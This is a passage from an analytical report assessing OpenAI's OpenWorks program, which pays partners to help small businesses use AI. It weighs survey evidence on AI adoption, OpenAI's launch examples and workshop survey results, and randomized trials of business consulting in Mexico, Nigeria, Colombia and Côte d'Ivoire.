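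A cut that size would be about 160 times the annual cost of 20 full OpenWorks stipends. The centers also get money from states and universities, so some would survive, but OpenAI could lose many of the advisers it is now training. OpenWorks would be far too small to replace them. Even 1,000 partners, each helping 24 businesses a year, would reach only 24,000 businesses, while the SBDC network serves a million entrepreneurs.

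## Whether small businesses lack AI help

OpenAI's case for OpenWorks is that small businesses would gain from AI but use too little of it because they lack hands-on help. Either claim could be true without the other. A coin-operated laundromat with almost no paperwork may have little use for AI, even with help. A caterer who writes 40 quotes a week might gain a lot from AI but set it up herself. A partner's visit matters most to a business that has a suitable task and would not set up AI for it alone.

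### How many small businesses use AI

The U.S. Census Bureau tracks AI use through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million employers outside farming. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of them, or some 117,000 businesses, responded between November 2025 and February 2026, when the survey included extra questions about AI.

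Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to October 4, 2026. Among businesses with one to four employees, 23.3% had used AI in the previous two weeks, about the same as the 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. The rate was 21.1% for businesses with five to nine employees and 22.1% for those with 10 to 19. Larger businesses used AI more, with rates of 27.9% for 50 to 99 employees, 33.5% for 100 to 249 and 40.7% for 250 or more.

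AI use varies by type of business. In early May, about 14% of retailers used AI, compared with nearly 40% of businesses in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). OpenWorks accepts shops but not software companies, so a larger share of its participants will be new to AI than among businesses overall.

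AI use is also rising without OpenAI's visits. The national rate rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Since then, the Census Bureau has had to ask about "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new name for AI. The first two surveys with that wording gave rates of 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name does not seem to have confused many people.

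Other surveys give much higher rates. In the Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026), 46% of businesses with 1 to 499 employees used AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026) puts the rate at 66%, up from 58% a year earlier. In May 2026, the polling company Ipsos interviewed 1,070 people who work at small businesses, and half said they used AI at work, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation (2026).

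The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in data from Ramp, a corporate spending company, paid for an AI product in September 2026. Small businesses were less likely to pay for one than medium and large businesses. Payment records don't count businesses that use only free AI tools, and Ramp's customers may adopt new software more readily than most businesses.

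### Why the rates differ

Survey timing explains little of the gap between the Census Bureau's and the Reserve Banks' figures. The Reserve Banks collected responses between September and mid-November 2025, when the Census Bureau's rate was about 17%.

Measured AI use also depends on how surveys word their questions. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". A florist who used ChatGPT only for her advertisements could truthfully say no. The bureau then changed the question to "any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The European survey lists eight AI technologies, which probably reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget. It also leaves out businesses with fewer than 10 employees, so the 17% OpenAI cited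 for small businesses in Europe does not cover the smallest cafés and hairdressers.

The share of businesses that use AI also depends on whether one employee's use counts. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, from the NC Department of Commerce, reports that 17.9% of businesses nationally had used AI as a business in the past two weeks. When the Census Bureau separately asked whether employees had used AI for any work task in the past six months, 22.6% said yes. Counting employees' own use over a period 13 times as long therefore adds only about five percentage points.

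That is still far below the Reserve Banks' 46%. Their question also counted any employee's use, but it explicitly included AI features in software the business already had, so a shop whose accounting program sorts receipts automatically could answer yes. The samples also differ. The Reserve Banks find respondents with the help of local business groups and warn that their sample is not random. About 81% of respondents chose to answer the optional AI questions at the end, and they may have been more interested in AI than the rest.

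Surveys of workers measure the share of workers whose employer uses AI, which can differ widely from the share of employers that use it. In a town with nine two-person shops that don't use AI and one 82-person factory that does, only 10% of employers use AI, but 82% of workers have an employer that does. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found a similar contrast nationally: about 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while a survey of senior leaders implied that 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had. The Chamber Foundation writes that 43% of businesses with two to nine employees use AI, but Ipsos interviewed workers, so the figure should be the share of workers at businesses of that size whose employer uses AI.

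Owners and staff may also see the same workplace differently. *Ipsos and U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation Survey Questionnaire* (Fwu and Cosar, 2026) reports that 29% of the 750 owners and operators in a separate Ipsos survey said leadership mostly drove AI use in their business, compared with 11% of workers. An owner who fills in a Census form may not know that a cashier uses ChatGPT to check her emails.

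The Census figure, between a fifth and a quarter, is probably the best guide to how many small businesses use AI as a regular part of their operations. The Reserve Banks' figure is closer to the share that use it at all. Much of that use is light. About half of the businesses that used AI told the Reserve Banks they were still experimenting, and only 7% had fully integrated it. In the Foundation's survey, 6% of workers who used AI used it to automate workflows with little human involvement. An OpenWorks partner who builds such workflows would offer something few small businesses have, even where the staff already use ChatGPT every day.

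### OpenAI's four million entrepreneurs

OpenAI estimates from users' messages, rather than a survey, that at least four million Americans used ChatGPT for a business in March 2026. *Main Street Entrepreneurship, Powered by ChatGPT* (Wadman, 2026) describes the method. OpenAI took a random sample of more than 300,000 U.S. users on its consumer plans and ran a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on all their messages from that month. No human read the messages. OpenAI counted a person only if their messages clearly linked them to a business and showed either real business activity or work on a specific idea. It then presumably scaled up the result to all its U.S. consumer users.

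These rules miss some business owners. They exclude anyone who uses only ChatGPT Business, and a plumber who asks for help with a letter but never mentions that he owns the company. Wadman therefore calls four million a lower bound. That is reasonable if the classifier rarely flags people who don't own businesses, but Wadman gives no error rate. If the four million were 5% of users and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, nearly a fifth of the four million would not be business owners.

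The estimate also counts people, so it can't be turned into an adoption rate for businesses. Two sisters who own a bakery count twice, and a freelance designer with no employees is included even though she falls outside the Census survey. OpenAI says about 29% of the people were only planning a business, which leaves roughly 2.8 million who were running one. The total also doesn't measure how often people used ChatGPT, whether its answers were good, or whether they wanted help.

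OpenAI finds that people with a running business make up 67% of these users on the free plan and 81% on the expensive Pro plan. It suggests that demand deepens when AI becomes part of real commercial work. But people with a running business may simply have more money to spend on software than people still planning one.

The analysis supports the claim that ordinary businesses can find uses for AI. Home and trade services made up 12% of the active group, health and beauty practices 11%, and restaurants and other hospitality businesses 8%. It is weaker evidence that owners need a visiting consultant, since most of these people presumably started using AI without one. OpenAI described AI as a source of skills that might otherwise require outside consultants, and six months later it offered to pay outside consultants to help owners use AI.

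Both positions can be right if owners manage simple tasks alone but get stuck on harder ones. Marketing and copywriting was the largest use among active entrepreneurs, at 26%, followed by customer communication at 11%. An owner can do much of this work by typing a request and copying the answer. Connecting an agent to a booking system is harder, but the analysis does not separate simple uses from complicated ones.

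### The reasons businesses give

The Reserve Banks asked the 33% of businesses with no plans to use AI why they had none. They asked businesses that used AI, and the 15% that planned to start within a year, what challenges they faced. A dash means the option did not appear for that group.

| Reason or challenge | No plans to use AI | Plan to use AI | Use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 56% | – | – |
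| Prefer not to use it | 30% | – | – |
| Finding or adapting tools to meet the business's needs | 19% | 54% | 43% |
| Data security and privacy | 18% | 29% | 28% |
| Accuracy | 17% | 25% | 46% |
| Ethical or social concerns | 16% | 19% | 18% |
| Cost | 13% | 32% | 21% |
| Too difficult or confusing | 13% | – | – |
| Time | 12% | 37% | 25% |

Most businesses that reject AI do not blame a lack of help. A third of businesses reject AI, and 13% of those find it too difficult or confusing, which is only about 4% of all businesses.

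The case for OpenWorks is much stronger among users and planners. 43% of users and 54% of planners had trouble finding a tool and fitting it to the business, which is close to a partner's job. Those who had trouble make up about 28% of all small employers, compared with 6% from the group with no plans. OpenWorks would probably do more good by looking for owners who have started with AI and got stuck than by trying to persuade those who see no use for it.

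However, "not applicable" is hard to interpret. A locksmith who gives that answer may have thought carefully and decided he has no use for AI, or he may never have considered that it could draft his invoices. Among North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI, about 63% called it not applicable and roughly 22% cited a lack of knowledge about it, according to the NC Department of Commerce. Some of the 63% may also lack knowledge without realizing it. In the Foundation's survey, 41% of workers said it was unclear how AI applied to their business.

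*AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026) examines owners' comments from a 2024 survey. Some wanted to use AI but lacked the time, money or knowledge. Others had decided against it, for instance because their business depended on human contact or because they worried about accuracy and intellectual property. In the 2024 survey, nearly 40% of respondents used AI or planned to. The share was 61% in the Reserve Banks' survey a year later, so some of the doubters may have changed their minds.

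Among businesses that use AI, 71% told the Reserve Banks that it had raised their productivity. But businesses that expect to gain from AI are the most likely to adopt it, so these results may not carry over to doubters, such as a locksmith who sees no use for it.

Lack of skills appears more important in one regional survey. In May 2026 the St. Louis Fed surveyed businesses in its district, which covers Arkansas and parts of six other states. About a third reported little or no use of AI. Of these, 38% cited a lack of skills, data or technical infrastructure, and 34% said AI tools were not yet useful for their business, according to the bank's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (2026).

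The St. Louis Fed survey is weaker evidence for OpenWorks than it first appears. TechInformed notes that the Fed did not restrict the survey to small businesses or publish the number of respondents to the AI questions. One respondent was a hospital system. If 50 businesses answered the question about reasons, the difference between 38% and 34% would be two businesses. The first answer also combines three problems, and a partner who can teach a skill in an afternoon may not be able to do much about missing data.

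Goldman Sachs' *Ninety-three percent report positive business impact* most directly supports the claim that owners want help. In it, 73% of small business owners said more training and resources would help them use AI. However, the respondents belong to Goldman's small-business network, and 76% of them already used AI. Owners can also easily agree that more resources would help, and their answer doesn't show whether they need several days with an expert or would do just as well with a free course.

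### Barriers a visiting expert could remove

A partner is well placed to deal with confusion and with tools that don't fit, as in the plumbing example. The partner could also check whether "not applicable" was true by spending a morning watching a garage take bookings.

A partner can partly address concerns about accuracy and privacy by building in a check, such as having the owner approve every quote, and by keeping payroll files away from the agent. The owner still has to do the checking, and a business whose regulator or customers forbid sharing their records may not be able to use an agent. OpenWorks also provides the advice for free, but it pays for the software for only three months.

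Poor records can prevent even a good adviser from helping a business. If a landscaper keeps his job notes on paper, AI can now read photographs of them, and a partner might turn a box of notes into a usable customer list in a day. But if he has never written down what he charged or how long each job took, a partner can only help him start keeping records and wait several months, because a forecast based on his guesses could be worse than none.

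Other businesses have no task suited to AI, or their owners do not want to use it. A potter who sells a few pieces a week at a market may enjoy writing her own labels. A partner could help by confirming that she is missing little, but this would not produce a tool or a success story.

Lack of time is the most awkward barrier because the visits also take up the owner's time. The partner can do the building, but only the owner can explain why one customer gets a discount and another must pay in advance. If a project took six hours of the owner's time and then saved her half an hour a week, she would need 12 weeks to get those hours back, and by then the free subscription would be about to end.

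## What OpenAI's examples and workshop survey show

OpenAI's evidence that hands-on help works comes mainly from three projects it described when it launched OpenWorks and from a survey of owners who attended the Small Business Jam in 2025. Nearly all the figures are the owners' estimates.

### The three launch projects

Williams gives figures for all three projects.

| Business | Problem | What it built | Claimed result | Who made the estimate |
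|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Things, a Fargo shop that sells miniatures and small gifts | Keeping track of more than 1,000 products | An inventory system, made with ChatGPT, that connects to the shop's existing stock tools | Similar software would have cost about $50,000 to commission | One of the owners |
| A Fargo sign maker, probably Sign Badgers | Slow stock checks and comparisons of suppliers' prices | Automatic versions of both, made with ChatGPT and Codex | Work that took hours now takes 15 to 20 minutes | The company |
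| A Charleston vegetable grower, probably Ghost Grow 843 | Finding restaurants that might buy the produce | A list of restaurants and chefs, with a personalized email for each | Replies rose from 20% to 75%, and the grower gained ten customers in four months | The owner |

Williams names only Tiny Things. The other two names come from photo file names on OpenAI's program page, so they are likely correct but not certain.

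At least one of the projects began well before the launch. The grower already had four months of results in November, so its project must have started by late July. OpenAI was still recruiting its first partners in December. Williams writes that an expert from the program helped Tiny Things, but does not say who. An OpenAI employee or a hand-picked consultant could be more skilled than the average partner who later applies through the form, and may have had more time for each business. Two of the three businesses are in Fargo, which suggests that OpenAI tried out the idea there.

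The $50,000 figure for Tiny Things is the owner's estimate of what a custom system would have cost. It may be right, although Williams does not mention a quote from a developer. But a shop that sells miniatures would probably never have spent that much on software. If the system saves the staff five hours a week at $20 an hour, it saves $5,200 a year, and the shop would need almost ten years to earn back $50,000. A more realistic alternative would have been a ready-made inventory program, or a freelancer who also uses Codex and charges much less than a software company once did.

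The estimate is more useful for judging what the help cost OpenAI. At the full-stipend rate of $2,000 a day, $50,000 would pay for 25 days. If the expert built the system in five days, OpenAI would pay $10,000. Williams does not say how many hours the expert worked, how long the owners used to spend on stock, how often the new system's count is wrong, or whether the staff still rely on it. The owners could check the count in an afternoon by counting 50 products on the shelves and comparing the results with the system's numbers.

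The sign maker's claim is the easiest of the three to believe because it compares the same task before and after, and the company could see the difference for itself. How much time this saves overall depends on how often the company does the task. Williams doesn't say how often that is, or how many hours the task used to take. If it took two hours and now takes 20 minutes, the company saves about 20 hours a year by doing it monthly, 87 hours by doing it weekly, and more than 400 by doing it every working day.

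It is also unclear whether the 15 to 20 minutes include checking the results. A price comparison can mistakenly match two aluminum sheets of different thickness, and one bad order could cost more than several weeks of saved time is worth. The company may also have found cheaper suppliers, a benefit the time figure doesn't include.

### The grower's emails

The rise in the grower's reply rate from 20% to 75% is the most striking of the launch figures, and the hardest to interpret without the number of emails sent. If all ten new customers came from emails, the grower must have sent at least 13 or so at the higher rate, since only restaurants that replied could become customers. The earlier rate could be based on as few as five emails, with one reply. If the grower sent five emails before and 16 after, chance alone would produce a rise this large about one time in 20.

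The improvement could therefore be luck, but that is not the most likely explanation. A bigger problem is that the project changed both the list of restaurants and the emails. A chef who already buys local greens is more likely to answer even a dull message, so most of the improvement may have come from choosing better restaurants. That would still be a benefit of AI, but it would mean the next grower should focus more on research than on wording. Some of the replies may also have been polite refusals.

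If the grower is Ghost Grow 843, it was doing well before OpenWorks. Lowcountry Local First's Charleston business directory lists it as a member since 2024 that sells microgreens and lettuce to restaurants, households and small grocery stores. Charleston City Paper reports that its owner, Garret Fleming, grows greens on towers in his backyard and supplies some of the city's finest restaurants. According to an undated Beyondish profile, the business was growing so quickly that Fleming planned to open a physical store. A business like that might have gained several customers in four months without OpenWorks, and there is no figure for the previous four months to compare against.

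The size of the new orders matters too. According to Charleston City Paper, the backyard towers hold up to 1,320 plants, with a few more towers in the garage. Ten restaurants ordering weekly deliveries could strain a farm that size, but if they only bought an occasional box of microgreens, they might add little revenue. Williams does not report revenue, the expert's hours, mistakes in the emails, or whether the grower still finds customers this way.

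### How much the expert added

Some owners appear to have done similar projects alone. OpenAI Academy's *Small Business*, a collection of customer stories, includes Teri Moten, who runs a training business by herself and used ChatGPT Work to research rural school districts. Moten says it returned 48 contacts with personalized email drafts in about ten minutes, and she had a paid booking within ten days. Her project was nearly the same as the grower's, and her story doesn't mention outside help.

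Moten trains people to use AI, so a grower might not have managed as well. But the collection also includes Morgan Sterling, a builder in Hermosa Beach, California, who made a workflow that sorts subcontractors' bills into the right job folders and saves him five to six hours a week. If a builder can do that without a partner's visit, some of the owners whom partners help would have done it themselves too, perhaps a few months later. For those owners, the partner's contribution is the few months saved, plus whatever the partner did better than they would have.

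OpenAI also chose which projects to publish and has not said how many others there were. Three apparent successes would be an excellent record if it tried only three projects, but if it tried 60, these could be the best 5%, and the typical owner might have an unfinished tool that nobody uses. One clear success would prove that a small business can get something useful this way, and the sign maker's project comes close to that. To predict what the next business will get, OpenAI would have to count every project, including the ones that owners abandoned.

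### What happened at the Small Business Jam

The Jam reached more owners than the launch projects but gave each one much less help. OpenAI Academy's *Small Business AI Jam 2025* (2025) lists breakfast and opening remarks, a 90-minute introduction to ChatGPT, an hour for planning what to build, lunch, 90 minutes of building, and half an hour of demonstrations. There were about four owners to each OpenAI volunteer, so an owner could get about 23 minutes of undivided attention during the building session.

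The owners had help. OpenAI offered them introductory videos beforehand and gave them a pack of ready-made prompts it had written with DoorDash. Owners and advisers from local business groups also attended.

Limited space probably does not explain most of the gap between the more than 1,000 registrations and the 530 owners who attended, because OpenAI had planned for more than 1,000 owners. It could explain part of the gap, since OpenAI Academy warned that registering did not guarantee a place. Those who came had volunteered to spend most of a working day on AI, so they were likely keener on it than the average owner. This matters less for predicting the results of OpenWorks, whose businesses also have to sign up, than for predicting what AI would do for small businesses in general.

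In OpenAI's survey after the event, 78% of participants said they left with a functional workflow, and 85% called the day very or extremely valuable. Of those surveyed, 92% said they would definitely apply what they had learned within 30 days, and 96% said they would recommend the Jam to another owner.

OpenAI does not say how many people answered the survey. If all 530 attendees did, about 413 left with a workflow. If only half did, about 207 of them left with one, and the true share of all attendees could be from 39%, if nobody else had a workflow, to 89%, if everybody else did. Owners who enjoyed the day are probably more willing to fill in a survey about it, so the true share is more likely below 78% than above.

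Even at face value, the result fell short of OpenAI's promise of a ready-to-use tool for every participant, because more than a fifth of respondents did not say they had one. TechInformed points out that OpenAI also did not define "functional". One owner might have used the word for a saved prompt that writes Instagram captions, and another for a tool that forecasts how many pickles to make.

The 92% figure measures intent. OpenAI released the results by December 15, 2025, 25 days after the event, before the 30 days were over. The company hoped that months later the owners would be saving time, finding customers and earning more, and in some cases hiring. A survey in the first few weeks could not test that. OpenAI Academy later published a story about one participant, Kaija Pack, who owns Break Life Houston, a "rage room" where customers smash objects to relieve stress. After the Jam, Pack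 began using ChatGPT to research competitors, explain her prices and bring in more weekday customers. This is some evidence of continued use, but the summary includes no figures for visitors or sales.

Satisfaction scores are also a poor guide to how much help owners need. OpenAI reports that 83% of attendees were very satisfied with a one-hour online session in December, and that 85% found the full day in person very or extremely valuable. The questions were different, and people who join an online session may expect less. Still, if an hour online and a full day in person get similar scores, a high score for an OpenWorks visit would not show that the visit was worth thousands of dollars.

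### What individual owners built

OpenAI's profiles of participants show what a day at the Jam could produce. Mike Manidis, who owns a skate shop in San Francisco, had not used AI in his business before. He estimated that he had been spending about ten hours a week entering new products into Shopify, his shop's sales software. At the Jam he found a way for ChatGPT to read suppliers' catalogs and lay out the product descriptions for him to copy and paste. OpenAI does not report how long the job took afterwards, and he still had to paste in the text and presumably check it.

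Jessica Dolcy, a consultant in New York, built a custom chatbot to help her decide which contracts to bid on. It reads requests for proposals, the documents in which governments and other organizations invite bids, and goes through a checklist. Some of these documents run to 50 pages, and she estimated that the tool saved her 30 to 45 minutes on each. Its most expensive mistake would be advising her to skip a contract she would have won, which would be hard to notice. She could check for this by reading a few of the requests it advised her to skip.

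Leona Milton's restaurant business in Detroit has six employees. According to OpenAI, she was saving two hours a week with AI, and the volunteers helped her find ways to forecast demand and avoid counting stock by hand every day. That figure is believable, and the saving is useful for a business of that size, but it is well below the five hours OpenAI later advertised.

### How the claims changed by July 2026

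When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT for small business program, it wrote that 78% of Jam participants "built a functional AI workflow in a single day" and that 42% "saved more than five hours a week with the help of AI". It hoped to "recreate this success" at its new events.

The first figure comes from the original survey, in which 78% of owners said they left with a workflow. By July, it was presented as fact that they had built one. The difference is small if the owners were honest and knew what a working tool looks like, but many were beginners who had tried theirs for less than two hours.

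The change to the second figure matters more. TechInformed traced the 42% to an OpenAI chart in which 21% of participants reported saving five to ten hours a week and another 21% reported saving ten or more. "More than five" is therefore slightly wrong, because the lower group includes people who saved exactly five. More importantly, the chart covers participants' use of AI in general and does not measure the effect of the Jam. Its heading describes time savings "from AI" and adds that nearly three-quarters of participants used AI weekly.

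Many of them had used ChatGPT long before November. Dolcy already considered herself a "power user". Damien Kinkela, a restaurant manager at the Miami event, used it to forecast purchasing and staffing needs from sales data. If someone like Kinkela was saving ten hours a week before he arrived and learned nothing at the event, he would still count toward the 42%. OpenAI could have measured the Jam's effect better by asking how much time people saved before and after it. For example, if 35% had already been saving five hours a week, the increase would be only seven percentage points.

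OpenAI's sentence credits the savings to AI, which is nearly correct if read literally. But most readers would take the savings as a result of the workshop, because the sentence comes straight after the 78% in a passage about what the Jams achieved. eCommerceNews US repeated both figures as results from the Jams. By then OpenAI had had eight months to ask the same owners whether they still used what they had built, but the announcement relied on the old survey. TechInformed notes that OpenAI's published evidence does not cover continued use, error rates or the time owners spend reviewing the output.

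In the same announcement, Kevin English, the owner of Keg Built, said ChatGPT saved him at least ten hours of data entry on one 30-page contractor quote. The figure may well be right, but TechInformed found no explanation of how he reached it. It also covers only one document, so his weekly saving depends on how often he gets one that long.

### OpenAI's lessons from the Jam

OpenAI drew five lessons from the event:

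- start with a real task that the owner does regularly;
- don't underestimate simple improvements, such as a better product description;
- connect email, documents and spreadsheets, which helped more than any single prompt;
- build on what owners already know, because those who understood their customers and numbers could spot AI's mistakes;
- let owners learn from each other.

These are the organizers' impressions, and OpenAI gives no figures to support them. They seem sensible, though they don't all favor OpenWorks. A visiting partner can watch the staff do a weekly task and has time to connect the shop's systems, which is hard in a 90-minute session. But OpenAI writes that a better product description can feel "transformative" to an owner who works alone, so a basic course may be enough for such an owner. Owners who meet one-on-one with a partner also miss the chance to learn from other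 owners. Manidis was surprised at the Jam by how much his fellow owners already used ChatGPT, which a private visit to his shop would not have shown him. The monthly community workshops may make up for some of this.

OpenAI could learn much more from OpenWorks at little extra cost. On the first visit, a partner could time the task the owner wants to improve, then time it again after one month and after three, including the minutes spent on corrections. OpenAI could publish the results for every business, along with the partner's hours and the number of tools owners had stopped using. It would still need a comparison group to estimate what the owners would have achieved alone. Businesses that sign up where there is no partner yet could provide a rough one, since they also wanted help, and OpenAI could ask them the same questions while they wait.

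## What trials of business advice and AI help found

OpenAI's launch examples can't show what the owners would have achieved without help. A randomized trial addresses this by taking businesses that all want help and using a lottery to choose which ones get it. Both groups then have roughly the same mix of ambitious owners, good locations and bad luck. If the groups are large enough, researchers can attribute a later difference in profit to the help.

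*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) separates laboratory trials, in which recruited people do tasks under controlled conditions, from field trials, in which people do their normal work. Laboratory trials are better for isolating why something works, but field trials matter more for OpenWorks because they are a better guide to what happens in a real business.

Even with a lottery, one group can get better businesses by chance, so researchers put a range around each estimate. They usually use a 95% confidence interval, which comes from a method that gives a range containing the true effect in about 95 of every 100 trials. If the interval includes zero, the help may have had no effect.

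### Four trials of consulting

Several trials have tested free or subsidized consulting, mostly in countries much poorer than the United States. *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises* (Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar, 2018) reports on a trial with businesses in the Mexican state of Puebla. *Improving Business Practices and the Boundary of the Entrepreneur* (Anderson and McKenzie) compares several kinds of help in Nigeria. *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting* (Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie, 2020) covers makers of car parts in Colombia. *Light touch, lean tally* (Lakemann, Beber and colleagues, 2024) tests a much smaller amount of help in Côte d'Ivoire. It is a preliminary draft, and its figures may have changed since.

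The table compares the help in these trials with one to four days of OpenWorks, at the full stipend rate.

| Program | Businesses in the trial | Expert time per business | Cost per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, individual consulting | 432, averaging 14 employees | 4 hours a week for a year, or 208 hours | $11,856 |
| Nigeria, individual consulting | 753 across all groups, with 2 to 15 workers | 88 hours over six to nine months | $4,000 |
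| Nigeria, outside specialist | Same trial | About a day a week for nine months | About $2,000 |
| Colombia, individual consulting | 159 across all groups, averaging 59 employees | 500 hours | $28,950 |
| Colombia, group consulting | Same trial | 408 hours, shared with the rest of the group | $10,500 |
| Côte d'Ivoire, individual consulting | 262 offered help | Under 5 hours on average | €345 |
| OpenWorks | No trial yet | 8 to 32 hours | $2,000 to $8,000 |

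### A year of weekly visits in Mexico

As in OpenWorks, the owner and the consultant in the Mexican program chose the problems together, after a day of diagnosis. Bookkeeping, marketing and long-term planning came up most often. Unlike OpenWorks, which is free, the program required owners to pay between 10% and 30% of the fee, and only 80 of the 150 businesses that won a place took the help. Most of the others said they could no longer afford their share.

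Bruhn and colleagues still compared all 150 with the 282 businesses that had not won a place. Comparing only the 80 would have biased the result, because those businesses were already larger and more productive than the 70 that dropped out. OpenAI would face the same problem if it compared businesses that finished an OpenWorks project with businesses that never started one.

After a year, the businesses offered consulting had sales about 31% higher than expected from their staff and assets, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 73%. Their monthly profit was about $5,800 higher than the comparison group's average of $11,460. But the interval for that difference runs from about $5,600 lower to about $17,200 higher, so it is unclear whether the typical owner made more money.

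Government payroll records showed a more striking difference: between 2010 and 2014, the businesses offered consulting had 57% more employees than the comparison group, after adjusting for the difference between the groups before the program. This estimate is less reliable than it looks because the researchers received only group averages, for confidentiality reasons. It therefore rests on 14 numbers, one for each group in each of seven years. The difference in employees was not large enough to rule out chance in any single year.

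A single business can also strongly affect the published averages. In 2013, the 89 businesses in the consulting group with payroll records averaged about 17 employees, but their sizes varied so widely that at least one must have had about 500. Without that business, the group's average would have been at most 11, compared with 10 in the other group. The consulting group had started out slightly smaller, so consulting may still have helped its other businesses grow. It may also have contributed to the largest business's growth, but the owner of a typical bakery could not expect to grow that much.

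Individual consulting can also do harm. Bruhn and colleagues cite an earlier trial in very small businesses in which the effect was negative at first and later disappeared. One possible reason is that owners who spend time on new methods have less time for customers.

### Teaching owners or doing the work in Nigeria

The Nigerian trial is useful for judging OpenWorks because it compared teaching an owner with having somebody else do the work. VoxDev's *Specialised hiring and entrepreneurial success* (2021) describes five groups of about 150 businesses each, in Lagos and Abuja. One group got no help, another got business training (25 hours online and 12 days in person), and a third got consulting. The last two groups got subsidies, one to hire a full-time marketing or finance specialist and the other to bring in an outside specialist, who typically came one day a week. The subsidies fell over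 time, so the owners gradually took over the cost.

Although the training course was much longer than a Small Business Jam, it had only a small effect on how the owners ran their businesses, and that effect could have been due to chance. Businesses with a hired or outside specialist improved their marketing practices by eight to ten percentage points. Consulting and outside specialists both improved sales, profits and employment, and Anderson and McKenzie found that the specialists did at least as well as the consultants at half the cost.

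With an outside specialist, monthly profit rose by about $100, from about $1,000. VoxDev calls the improvement statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce it, but does not give a confidence interval. The effects lasted for at least the two years that the researchers followed the businesses. Specialists helped owners choose new products that customers wanted and improved the businesses' social media. After the subsidy ended, businesses kept at least a third of the specialists at their own expense.

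These results support OpenAI's decision to pay people who can build things as well as teach. But a specialist who came every week for nine months, nearly 40 times in all, could see which advertisements failed and try others. An OpenWorks partner who comes twice has only one chance to correct a mistake.

### Individual and group consulting in Colombia

In Colombia, consultants first spent two weeks diagnosing every company's problems, including those of the comparison group, at a cost of $3,553 per company. The comparison companies therefore got more expert attention than most OpenWorks businesses are likely to get, and the trial measured only the effect of further consulting.

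After the diagnosis, 53 companies got individual consulting and another 53 joined groups of three to eight. The groups met mostly away from their factories, with monthly visits to each company. Companies in the comparison group used 56% of the recommended management practices, and both kinds of consulting raised that share by eight to ten percentage points.

The financial results were clearer for group consulting than for individual consulting. Iacovone and colleagues found that sales at firms in the groups rose by 28% to 33% over the next three years. Their annual profit rose by an average of $273,000 (95% interval $17,400 to $528,000). Sales at firms that received individual consulting rose by 5% to 13%, but one version of that estimate has an interval from −7% to 38%.

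Group consulting may have worked better because owners could compare their own methods with those of similar companies and had someone to call when a new system failed. But the difference could also be due to chance, since some of the comparisons were consistent with equal effects. The group program also began more than a year later, after the Colombian currency had fallen and made imported parts more expensive.

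*Group Consulting Continues to Benefit Firms after a Decade* (Iacovone, McKenzie and Maloney, 2026) followed the same companies for up to ten years. By September 2024, 75% of the comparison group was still in business. Survival was 13 percentage points higher among companies that had been offered group consulting, with an interval from about −1 to 27 points. The estimate for individual consulting was slightly negative and could easily have been due to chance.

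In 2021 and 2022, average annual profit was $475,000, or 48%, higher with group consulting than without it, but the 95% interval runs from about $50,000 lower to about $1 million higher. Among companies that survived, profit measured in percentage terms was only about 2% higher. Much of the average gain therefore probably came from companies that would otherwise have closed, or from large companies that grew.

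A few years after the program, the group companies were still using more good management practices than the others. In interviews, owners said that practices lasted when they became part of the company's internal systems, and that some disappeared when staff left. In an earlier trial in India that Iacovone and colleagues cite, companies had dropped half of the new practices after nine years.

The Colombian researchers suspected that the consultants had spent too much of the early period collecting performance figures and too little making quick improvements that would have convinced the owners. OpenWorks seems likely to have the opposite problem, because a partner can show an owner a useful tool on the first day but may leave without finding out whether it improves the business.

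### What a few days of help can do

OpenWorks offers much less time than the programs in Mexico, Nigeria and Colombia. If a partner spends two eight-hour days with a business, it gets 16 hours, less than a fifth of the consulting time in Nigeria and less than a tenth of the time in Mexico. OpenAI also pays far more per hour, $250 for a partner with a full stipend who works four days a month, compared with about $57 in Mexico and $45 in Nigeria. The two days cost OpenAI about as much as the 88 hours of consulting cost in Nigeria.

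The program in Côte d'Ivoire is closer in length to OpenWorks. Its consultants visited each business twice on average and spent less than five hours with it. They diagnosed problems in finance and staff management, recommended changes and supplied tools such as templates for accounts. Businesses could also attend 12 webinars. Lakemann and colleagues found no significant effect on the businesses' performance or number of employees. The average estimates for revenue and profit were positive, but a few businesses at the top accounted for the gains, and the effect on most was close to zero.

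The visits did get more employees written contracts and at least the minimum wage, and the improvement was still there 18 months later. The organizers had asked the consultants to emphasize employment, so a short visit may be enough to change one thing the adviser concentrates on. This favors narrow OpenWorks projects, such as answering every request for a quote within a day, over general efforts to get a business to "use AI".

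Cheap help can be worthwhile even if it produces only a small gain. David McKenzie, who also worked on the trials in Nigeria and Colombia, found in a review cited by Lakemann and colleagues that business support programs raise profits by about 10% and sales by 5% on average. A single trial can easily miss effects of that size, so the lack of a significant result in Côte d'Ivoire is a reason to expect modest gains from short visits, but it does not prove that the visits are useless.

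### AI as the adviser

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial of AI help for small businesses, with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. Some could ask an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4 for business advice over WhatsApp. The others got a written business guide.

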